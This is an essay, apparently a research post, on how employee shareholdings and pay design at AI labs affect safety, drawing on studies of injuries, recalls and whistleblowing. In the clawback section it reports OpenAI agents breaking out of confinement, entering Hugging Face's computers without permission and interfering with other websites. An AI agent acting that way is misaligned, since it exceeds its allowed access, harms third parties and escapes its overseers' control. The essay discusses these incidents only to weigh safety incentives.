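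In *Employee Ownership, Participation and Workplace Safety*, a published reply, Kardas (1997) warned researchers not to assume that employees who own a company also take a large part in running it. That distinction matters at AI labs too. At Anthropic, for example, staff own valuable shares but the seven founders have 50.1% of the general vote.

More recent evidence is more favourable. ESOPs are American retirement plans that hold shares in the employer. *Establishments Which Adopt ESOPs Generally Become Safer Over Time* (Palis and Kruse, 2024) compared 40,889 workplaces covered by these plans with 212,044 others between 2016 and 2019. After adjustment for industry, size, union membership and other differences, the workplaces with plans had 9% to 13% fewer injuries and illnesses.

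Five large companies, including Wal-Mart and Target, ran 44% of the workplaces with plans. A shop assistant with a few Wal-Mart shares in a pension has much less at stake than an AI researcher with millions of dollars in one company. Large retailers may also have better safety programmes for reasons unrelated to who owns the stock.

Palis and Kruse therefore also followed 374 companies that adopted a plan during those years. Injury rates fell significantly in the second year after adoption, though they call their evidence preliminary. The 9% to 13% figure comes from comparing workplaces with and without plans, although Blasi presented it in testimony to the US Senate as the result of a before-and-after analysis.

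### The best-designed study

Chen, Ofosu and colleagues (2025) found in *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety* that options for ordinary staff led to fewer injuries at work. An American accounting rule, FAS 123R, had given companies a reason to grant fewer options by making them deduct the cost from their reported profits. The researchers looked at how injury rates changed around the time of the rule, so they did not have to rely only on comparing companies that had chosen different kinds of pay. They also used an instrumental variable, a statistical method that tries to isolate differences in option pay unrelated to safety.

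Staff with options might report fewer of their injuries, which would make a workplace look safer than it was. Chen and colleagues tested whether a fall in whistleblowing about safety could explain their finding and concluded that it could not. Their study has the best design of any on ordinary employees' shares and options.

Options probably helped because they persuade experienced people to stay and give colleagues a reason to help one another. The effect was stronger in companies whose staff could easily change employers, as AI researchers can. But the employees themselves were the ones who benefited, and an engineer at an AI lab who looks out for colleagues will not necessarily take the same care over strangers whom a model might harm.

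If Chen and colleagues are right, the accounting rule made workplaces more dangerous wherever it led companies to grant ordinary staff fewer options. But its effect on chief executives' pay seems to have made workplaces safer. The American Accounting Association's *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* summarises a study of 1,916 American companies from 2000 to 2018, which measured how much a chief executive's options gained in value when the share price became more volatile. Companies one standard deviation higher on this measure had 6.7% more workplace violations, including breaches of safety and labour law. Lower safety spending and heavier workloads partly explained the link. Violations became less frequent and less severe after the rule took effect, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are CEOs Encouraged to Take Too Much Risk?* (2020).

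So options appear to make workplaces safer when ordinary staff hold them and more dangerous when the chief executive does. The two results are compatible. If companies cut both kinds of options at once, the cut to the chief executive's options should have reduced injuries, hiding part of the effect that Chen and colleagues found.

### Injuries at companies that just meet forecasts

Analysts forecast listed companies' profits every quarter, and a company that falls short can lose a great deal of value. When eBay missed the forecast for late 2004 by one cent a share, its share price fell 22%, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). An employee with $1 million in eBay stock would have lost $220,000.

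Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined what companies do to avoid such disappointments. They matched forecasts with 2002–2011 injury records from individual factories and shops at 868 companies, according to Metroforensics (2017). About one worker in 24 suffered an injury or illness at companies that met or just beat the forecast, compared with one in 27 at companies that missed it or beat it comfortably, OHS Insider reports. For a company with 10,000 workers, that is about 46 more injuries or illnesses a year.

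After adjustment for other differences, injury rates were still 5% to 15% higher when a company met or narrowly beat its forecast. These companies had increased workloads and made unusual cuts to spending that managers could postpone, which may have included safety training or maintenance. This fits Peter Madsen's finding that airlines had the most accidents when their profits were close to their goals.

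Caskey and Ozel did not examine who owned shares, so their study cannot show that staff shareholdings caused injuries. Close attention from the stock market is not always harmful. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at companies with more analysts following them, especially where internal oversight was weak. Managers also discussed safety more often in calls with investors when more analysts took part. The danger seems to come from needing to reach a particular number, and outsiders who ask about safety can help offset it.

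### Options and product recalls

Product recalls are closer than workplace injuries to the harm that AI labs might do to the public, because they involve risks to customers rather than to a company's own workers. Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, studied companies in two industries regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration. According to Public Citizen, they averaged the proportion of a chief executive's pay that came in options over two years, then looked at later recalls. Companies that paid their chief executives more heavily in options were more likely to have a recall, and had more of them.

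Gilroy (2015) explains in *Throwing caution to the wind* that boards often grant options to encourage risk-taking. A board that wanted bold new products might choose both the options and the products that later failed, so changing the options alone might not prevent the recalls. The study also did not look at restricted stock, which loses value when a product fails and so may have a different effect.

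Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger, because a company has to discover a fault and act on it before a recall can happen. A careful company might therefore have more recalls than one that ignores complaints. The link between stock options and recalls was weaker for founders and long-serving chief executives. That is mildly reassuring about Anthropic, which its founders still run, but the study did not test whether founders' large shareholdings explained the weaker link.

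### Fixing a danger and telling people about it

Staff shareholders can want a safer company and still keep quiet about its faults, because preventing an accident protects the share price while revealing a danger can lower it. Suppose an employee with $1 million in shares discovers a flaw that has a 10% chance of causing an accident, which would cut the share price by 30%. The employee's expected loss from the flaw is $30,000. If colleagues can fix the flaw before anyone outside the company hears about it, the employee gains by reporting it internally.

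Now suppose the product is already on sale, and the only way to remove the danger is a public recall that would cut the share price by 5%. The recall would cost the employee $50,000, more than the flaw does, so the employee is better off financially if nobody mentions the flaw, even though customers would prefer a recall. OpenAI's exit agreements made this conflict much worse for people who left, because they risked losing the shares themselves as well as some of their value.

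Chen and colleagues' evidence that equity helps staff prevent accidents is better than Call and colleagues' evidence that it keeps them quiet, because only Chen and colleagues could use a change in the rules. But a company can usually reduce injuries at work without a costly public announcement. Staff at an AI lab might work hard to fix a weakness in a model before its release, yet say nothing in public about one they found afterwards.

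## Ways to change pay at AI labs, judged by these cases

Dario Amodei's 2025 award of restricted units at Anthropic depended on his staying at the company and on its stock market listing going ahead, according to Financial Express. Neither condition concerned harm that Anthropic's models might do to other people. No AI lab appears to make its employees' shares depend on safety, but people inside and outside the labs have suggested several ways to change what employees stand to gain or lose.

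### Cash for risk evaluators

Research on whether stock options keep employees silent about fraud offers some weak evidence for Adam Scholl's proposal to pay risk evaluators in cash. The proposal's cost depends on how much equity the evaluators now receive.

In the 2024 discussion of Scholl's post, one reply estimated that the large labs paid mid-level engineers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing the equity of a thousand such people would cost about $600 million a year in cash. Another reply pointed out that only a small fraction of staff evaluate risks.

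Pay has risen since then. Anthropic's share pay came to an estimated $1.1 billion in its latest reported quarter, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026). That is about $830,000 a year for each of its 5,300 staff. The figure excludes the restricted units, whose cost Anthropic could not count until it went public. NDTV Profit reports that $23.7 billion of the units' cost was still to come, over an average of 2.1 years, which would add very roughly $2 million per person per year.

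The table assumes a lab with 100 evaluators on average pay.

| Basis for the estimate | Shares to replace, per person | Cash needed for 100 evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| The 2024 discussion | $0.6 million a year | $60 million a year |
| OpenAI's average for 2025 | $1.5 million a year | $150 million a year |
| Anthropic, including restricted units | about $3 million a year | $300 million a year |
| Anthropic, buying out existing awards at $83 a share | $44 million, once | $4.4 billion, once |

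Even $300 million is less than 1% of Anthropic's $33 billion in revenue for the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Shareholders would also get most of the $300 million back, because the lab would issue fewer new shares.

The last row shows the harder problem. An evaluator who receives cash from now on but keeps $44 million in old awards still has nearly the same conflict of interest. The lab would have to buy out the old awards as well, or choose evaluators who never had any. The row uses the average from NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026), which doesn't show the large differences between employees or subtract what option holders must pay to exercise.

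A lab that doesn't pay its evaluators in shares also has to decide who counts as an evaluator. A definition based on job titles would miss a research director who can shorten the tests, and would include safety researchers who have no part in release decisions. A better definition would cover anyone whose written judgment the lab needs before it trains or releases a model, and anyone who can change that judgment before it reaches the person who decides. It should also cover people for a year or so after they leave the role. Otherwise, an evaluator who expects to return to a job paid in shares has a reason to please their future colleagues.

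Anthropic already pays the chair of its Long-Term Benefit Trust a fixed fee. But under a policy it adopted in September, it will pay its outside directors $325,000 a year in stock and $100,000 in cash, according to Financial Express. Replacing that stock with cash for the two directors on the safety and risk committee would cost only $650,000 a year, too little to justify leaving them with a conflict of interest.

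### Cancelling shares after a safety incident

An alternative is to keep paying staff in shares but hold some of them back for years, as British banks do with bonuses. A lab's rule might look like this:

- Staff covered: everyone who can approve or delay the training, testing or release of a leading model, everyone who runs its safeguards, and their managers up to the chief executive.
- Deferred pay: half of each year's share award, which the lab holds for five years.
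- Trigger: a model enters another organisation's computers without permission, or causes a death or at least $10 million of damage.
- Fault: the employee skipped a required safeguard, ignored a warning, or knew of the danger and did nothing.
- Decider: three people who neither work for the lab nor own its shares. They can cancel some or all of the employee's deferred shares.
- Period: the panel can cancel an award for any incident that comes to light during its five years.
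- Appeal: the employee has 60 days to go to an independent arbitrator, and the shares stay frozen until the arbitrator rules.

The five years allow time for problems to surface, since about 70% of bad outcomes at British banks came to light within four years. At Anthropic, the trust could appoint the panel. The safety and risk committee would be a worse choice because its members receive Anthropic stock.

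The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 would clearly have met the rule's trigger, because OpenAI's agents entered another company's computers without permission. If OpenAI had adopted the rule two years earlier, an employee who received the average award of about $1.5 million in each of those years would have had $1.5 million of deferred shares at risk, ignoring changes in the share price.

The panel would then look for fault. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) says OpenAI did not monitor the agents' reasoning even after catching them breaking out of confinement to work together. If the panel agreed, a manager who knew about that and let the test continue could lose the whole $1.5 million. An engineer who set up the test as instructed, with no reason to think it unsafe, would lose nothing.

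That seems fair, but Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI did, so OpenAI's staff had no chance to keep it secret. Other incidents were easier to hide. OpenAI's agents interfered with a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government websites. Koch says the company kept at least one incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that independent researchers told NPR the same thing.

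An engineer who skipped a safeguard might later discover that an agent got into a stranger's website. If the engineer tells the company, the panel cancels $1.5 million of shares. If the engineer says nothing, and there is a 30% chance (an invented figure) that outsiders find out, the average loss is $450,000. Reporting the accident costs the engineer about $1 million more on average than staying silent, so the rule makes the lab less likely to learn about its own accidents.

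The rule needs an exception like the one in aviation. An employee who reports an honest mistake within ten days of discovering it would keep the shares, while one who hides it could lose them all. Hiding a mistake would then cost the engineer $450,000 on average, and reporting it would cost nothing. The engineer's teammates could still lose money because of the report, and would probably say so, so the exception should cover their honest mistakes too.

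The exception weakens the rule as a deterrent to carelessness, but that is probably worth accepting, because a lab can fix a flaw it knows about and the rule would still punish people who ignored warnings.

The trigger also has to exclude breaches of confidentiality. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers dispute this. One of them, Jasmine Wang, said she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. If the rule counted a leak as a safety incident, a lab could cancel the shares of the people most likely to warn outsiders.

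Deferral also comes too late for many employees. By June 2026, vested options accounted for $50 billion of the $98 billion paper value of Anthropic's outstanding options, according to IBTimes UK. A new deferral rule would not apply to them unless their owners agreed.

### Cash that staff lose if the lab fails

Inside debt, such as deferred cash, could make an employee much more cautious than shares do. But to match society's limit in the launch model, an employee would need to hold ten times as much deferred cash as shares. At OpenAI's average award, that would be about $1.36 million in deferred cash per employee each year.

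This would save OpenAI money at first, but if it paid all 4,000 or so staff this way, it would owe them an extra $5.5 billion for every year they worked. Staff would probably ask for more in return for lending so much to an unprofitable employer.

Employees paid in deferred cash instead of shares would also give up most of the gains from success. Anthropic shares worth $1 million at the April 2026 tender price were worth $3.2 million at the listing price in November, while $1 million of deferred cash was still worth $1 million. If only one lab adopted inside debt, it could lose many of its best researchers to rivals that still offered shares. Britain avoided some of this difficulty by imposing deferral on all its large banks, although they still complained about recruitment.

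Another limit of inside debt is that executives lose it only if the company fails, which is why Dennis Muilenburg kept his after the 737 MAX crashes. Anthropic has enough cash that it could survive an accident that killed a great many people. A government might also rescue a lab it considered too important to lose. Trout lists the hope of a bailout among the things that weaken a company's reasons to be careful.

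The contract could cover both cases by cancelling the cash after a specified disaster or a state rescue, as Credit Suisse's contingent awards did for a rescue. Cancelling cash hurts the employee even when the shares are already worthless, so a lab that adopts the specimen rule would do better to defer cash than shares.

### Bonuses for safety scores

Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, paid its executives partly for safety. On 20 April 2010 the rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico while drilling a well for BP. The explosion killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees, and led to one of the largest oil spills in history. The following spring, Transocean told its shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety, with an "exemplary statistical safety record".

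Safety counted for a quarter of Transocean executives' annual cash bonuses. The company measured it by the rate of injuries that need more than first aid and by a score for how serious each incident could have been. Because of the deaths, the board gave no credit for the second measure. The executives still received about two-thirds of their target for safety, because the injury rate had been good. After a public outcry, they gave the safety part of their bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

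The injury rate measured how often workers were hurt, but it gave almost no warning of a blowout. A death raises the rate by as much as a cut that needs stitches. If a company has 18,000 workers and 135 of them have a recordable injury in a year, eleven deaths would raise its rate by only 8%, and a modest fall in slips and cuts would cancel that out.

The score could also distract people from the main hazard. On the day of the explosion, managers from BP and Transocean were visiting the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work. Preventing those injuries takes different skills from controlling the pressure in an oil well, so a good injury record is little evidence that a crew can control a well.

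An AI lab could easily make the same mistake by paying bonuses for fewer offensive answers, fewer customer complaints, or more blocked requests for dangerous information. These all matter, but staff could improve them every quarter while the lab's agents became harder to contain.

A better score would measure the safeguards against the worst accidents, for example by tracking how often expert testers can get an agent out of its restricted environment and how quickly the lab fixes the flaws they find. The testers should not report to anyone whose bonus depends on the result. Boeing's measure of rework hours and the inspection ratings of nuclear plants follow a similar principle, although nobody has shown that tying pay to them prevents disasters.

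Enough pay also has to depend on the safety score, and little of the Boeing chief executive's pay does. An AI researcher with $10 million in shares gains $500,000 from a 5% rise in the share price, so a $50,000 safety bonus would do little to change their mind about a profitable launch.

### Windfall equity

Another reply to Scholl suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if the company or the world produced AI that was safe and greatly improved people's lives. Ordinary shares in a lab, by contrast, can become very valuable even if its products do serious damage to outsiders.

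Paying employees if AI turns out well, whoever builds it, comes closer than any other design to rewarding what the public wants. An employee promised $10 million on those terms would lose $100,000 on average from a launch with a 1% chance of catastrophe. They would gain overall only if the launch also made a good outcome more likely by more than 1 percentage point, for instance by teaching the lab how to control later models. They would also lose nothing if a careful rival beat their lab.

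A contract that pays employees if AI turns out well would be extremely hard to write. Somebody would have to decide whether it had, and might need decades to be sure. If an employee values money 10% less for each year of waiting, $10 million in 15 years is worth about $2.1 million today. Employees may also doubt that the lab will still exist by then, or that a judge it appointed would ever admit that AI had turned out badly. An employee who sincerely believes that their lab is the most careful would still want it to win the race.

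Under the older windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies would promise to donate a large part of any extremely large profits. Staff would still receive their normal shares, but shares in a company that made such profits would be worth less because it would give much of the money away.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, worked out how such a promise might affect a race. In their model, taking more care slows a company down. Its "enmity", e, measures how bad it thinks a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the leading company is ahead by an amount Δ that is smaller than e, its chance of avoiding disaster is

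s = Δ / e

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the chance is only 25%. Now suppose every company promises to donate a fraction τ of the prize, and thinks a donation is a fraction d as bad as a disaster. Enmity then falls to

e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

If d is 0.2 and the companies pledge half the prize, enmity falls to 0.44 and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 45%. If they pledge 80%, enmity drops below 0.2 and the leader can be completely safe. The companies have less reason to cut corners because they lose less if another company wins. In the model, they also gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous.

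These results depend on every company joining and keeping its promise. They also assume that a company acts like one person who fears disaster, and that a disaster would destroy the prize's value for everyone. A company that expected to survive its own disaster would have less reason to sign.

Anthropic has something a little like a windfall clause. It issued about 847 million shares, just under 5% of the company, to a wholly owned public benefit subsidiary. These shares are worth about $70 billion at the listing price. Each time the share price rises by another 50%, the board may add up to 2% more, according to Mint. But the additions are optional, and even if the board gave away 2% of the company after each 50% rise, a shareholder's limit in the launch model would fall only from 33% to 32%. The founders' promises to donate 80% of their shares are larger, but Mint describes them as non-binding,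 and not all owners of rival labs have promised the same.

From 2019 until it reorganised in 2025, OpenAI capped how much its investors and employees could earn. The cap for its first investors was 100 times their original investment. A limit that high would hardly affect most decisions. For example, an investor whose stake had grown tenfold would still receive the full gain from a launch that raised the company's value by 50%.

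In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss doubts that even a strict cap would work. Large technology companies often invest in AI labs for reasons other than the return on their shares, such as early access to technology or sales of their own services. Several companies that supply Anthropic with computing power are or will be its shareholders. A supplier with capped shares would still profit from Anthropic's faster growth.

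Weiss also argues that people with capped profits become less willing to give up money now for later gains, and so may oppose spending on safety. That could be true of research that takes years to produce benefits. The argument is less convincing for a dangerous launch, because a cap reduces the holder's possible gain but not the possible loss.

### Shares in rival labs

Staff could swap some of their shares for shares in other labs. Someone who owns part of a rival loses less when that rival gets ahead, so the swap is another way to reduce what Bova and colleagues call enmity. But that person also has less to lose if their own lab fails.

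The launch model can show which effect is larger. The table gives the highest chance of ruin at which the risk-averse employee with $10 million in shares and $1 million in other wealth still wants to launch. It assumes that if their lab waits, a rival of the same size gains the $0.3 trillion that the lab loses.

| Where the $10 million is | Only their own lab is ruined | The rival is ruined too |
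|---|---|---|
| All in their own lab | 25% | 25% |
| Half in their own lab, half in the rival | 25% | 8% |
| Half in their own lab, half in other industries | 43% | 43% |

Holding a rival lab's shares makes almost no difference to an employee's caution when a disaster would ruin only one lab, because the two effects almost exactly cancel. But it makes the employee far more cautious when a disaster would bring down the whole AI industry. This might happen if a catastrophe led to a strict worldwide ban, much as Japan shut all its reactors after Fukushima.

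Spreading an employee's money across other industries makes them bolder, because it protects them from their lab's failure but leaves their motive to race. This assumes that other companies' shares do not fall, but a disaster that did $10 trillion of damage would surely hurt those too, which would restore some of the caution. An employee who sold every share in their own lab would also lose the motive to race, and would be in much the same position as Scholl's evaluators.

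Staff at different labs could exchange shares through a common pool, but lock-ups and bans on hedging would stop many of them from joining. Competition regulators might also object, because people who own shares in all the labs have less reason to cut prices or improve their products, as well as less reason to race. Jacob Coxon held OpenAI equity while he worked at Anthropic, so mixed holdings already exist, although his came from changing jobs.

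### Keeping the shares of people who speak up

In the earlier example of an employee with unvested shares, raising an alarm would lose the employee money on average if it raised the chance of dismissal by more than 0.2 percentage points. If the contract let whistleblowers keep 90% of their unvested shares, that threshold would rise to two percentage points. If they kept all of them, they would have no shares to lose by being fired.

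Anthropic has already agreed to something similar for its finance chief, Krishna Rao. If it dismisses him without cause, some of his unvested equity vests early, according to Financial Express. A lab could offer the same protection to any employee who has reported a serious danger. This would cost little, because the lab would pay only if it dismissed such an employee.

The words "without cause" would be a weak point. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired in October, says he was told the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI says it fired the three for breaking its procedures. Koch and his co-authors, who support AI whistleblowers, side with the researchers, but the public evidence does not settle who is right. A contract that let OpenAI decide whether it had cause would not have protected the three. An outside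 arbitrator should decide that, and the shares should keep vesting until the arbitrator rules.

The arbitrator would also have to deal with abuse, since an employee who expects to be fired for poor work might file a safety complaint to save their shares. Protecting only honest complaints made before the dismissal process began would prevent much of this.

Vested shares also need protection. In 2024 OpenAI withdrew its threat to cancel them, but a law would be safer than a company's assurance, because a company can reverse its policy.

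California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids AI labs from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers who can deal with it. Large labs must also provide an anonymous way to report. But the Act mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and it defines a catastrophe as roughly 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. An engineer on another team who discovers a smaller danger would have to rely on California's general protection for people who report a breach of the law.

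Anthropic's staff gained another protection when the company listed, because the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. The Act could help someone who reports that Anthropic misled investors about a model's safety, but would not help someone who reports a danger the company has honestly disclosed.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would protect people across the AI industry who report serious dangers or breaches of federal law, and entitle those who lose their jobs for doing so to reinstatement and double back pay. It does not appear to have passed. Neither the bill nor the California Act specifically addresses unvested shares, which may be worth many times an employee's salary.

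The voluntary accord the labs signed at the White House in September 2026 asks them to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their progress, according to AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, told AP that the accord was "no substitute for hard law". The monitoring teams will be of limited use if their members can lose millions of dollars because of what they find.

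### Liability and compulsory insurance

Governments could leave employees' pay alone and make labs pay for more of the harm they cause. The share price would then fall further after an accident, so employees who own shares would have more reason to prevent one. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, reports growing support for making AI companies pay for harm even when they were not careless. He warns that this rule might not work, could discourage companies from releasing models that anyone can download and modify, and might push labs to compete with their own customers. A lab that has to pay for a customer's misuse of its model may prefer to sell the finished service itself.

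Liability alone cannot deal with a disaster that ruins the lab, because a ruined lab cannot pay the damages (the judgment-proof problem). Compulsory insurance might help, since an insurer that would have to pay has a reason to inspect the lab beforehand. But insurance also makes a lab less careful, because somebody else pays for the damage. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. The insurer can charge reckless labs more, make them pay the first part of any loss, inspect their work, or refuse to cover them.

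Insurers do not always do these things. Trout notes that critics have found insurers charging too little to win customers, and encouraging clients to comply superficially or hide information. He therefore opposes a broad requirement to buy ordinary insurance and wants a narrow one for catastrophes, with a single specialised insurer for the few leading labs. Ideally the labs would own it jointly, as American power companies own their nuclear insurer. A lab could not use an insurer it owned alone, because it would be insuring itself with its own money.

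The launch model suggests that an insurer's power to refuse cover would matter far more than its prices. If the law required $20 billion of cover and a lab wanted to launch a model with a 20% chance of ruin, a fair premium would be $4 billion. The launch would raise the company's average value by $200 billion, so the premium would not deter the lab.

An insurer that had already accepted $500 million for the year's cover would gain nothing if the model succeeded and lose $20 billion if it failed, so it would lose money on average whenever the chance of ruin was above 2.5%. That is stricter than society's limit of 4.3%. If the law required a lab to have cover before a launch, as it requires American reactors to have insurance, the insurer could stop the launch, even though its $20 billion would pay for only a tiny part of a $10 trillion disaster.

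The insurer still has to recognise the danger. Trout considers the objection that nobody can price the risk of such new systems, and the same ignorance would make it hard for the insurer to know when to refuse cover. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic incident could cause more damage than it could insure against, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, citing the Wall Street Journal. If the labs owned the insurer jointly, they might also refuse cover to hold back a competitor, or approve one another's launches too easily. The insurer's inspectors should therefore be independent of the labs and own no shares in them.

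No government appears to require AI labs to carry catastrophe insurance. Trout, whose employer would gain from such a requirement, does not expect the specialised insurer to appear without a mandate.
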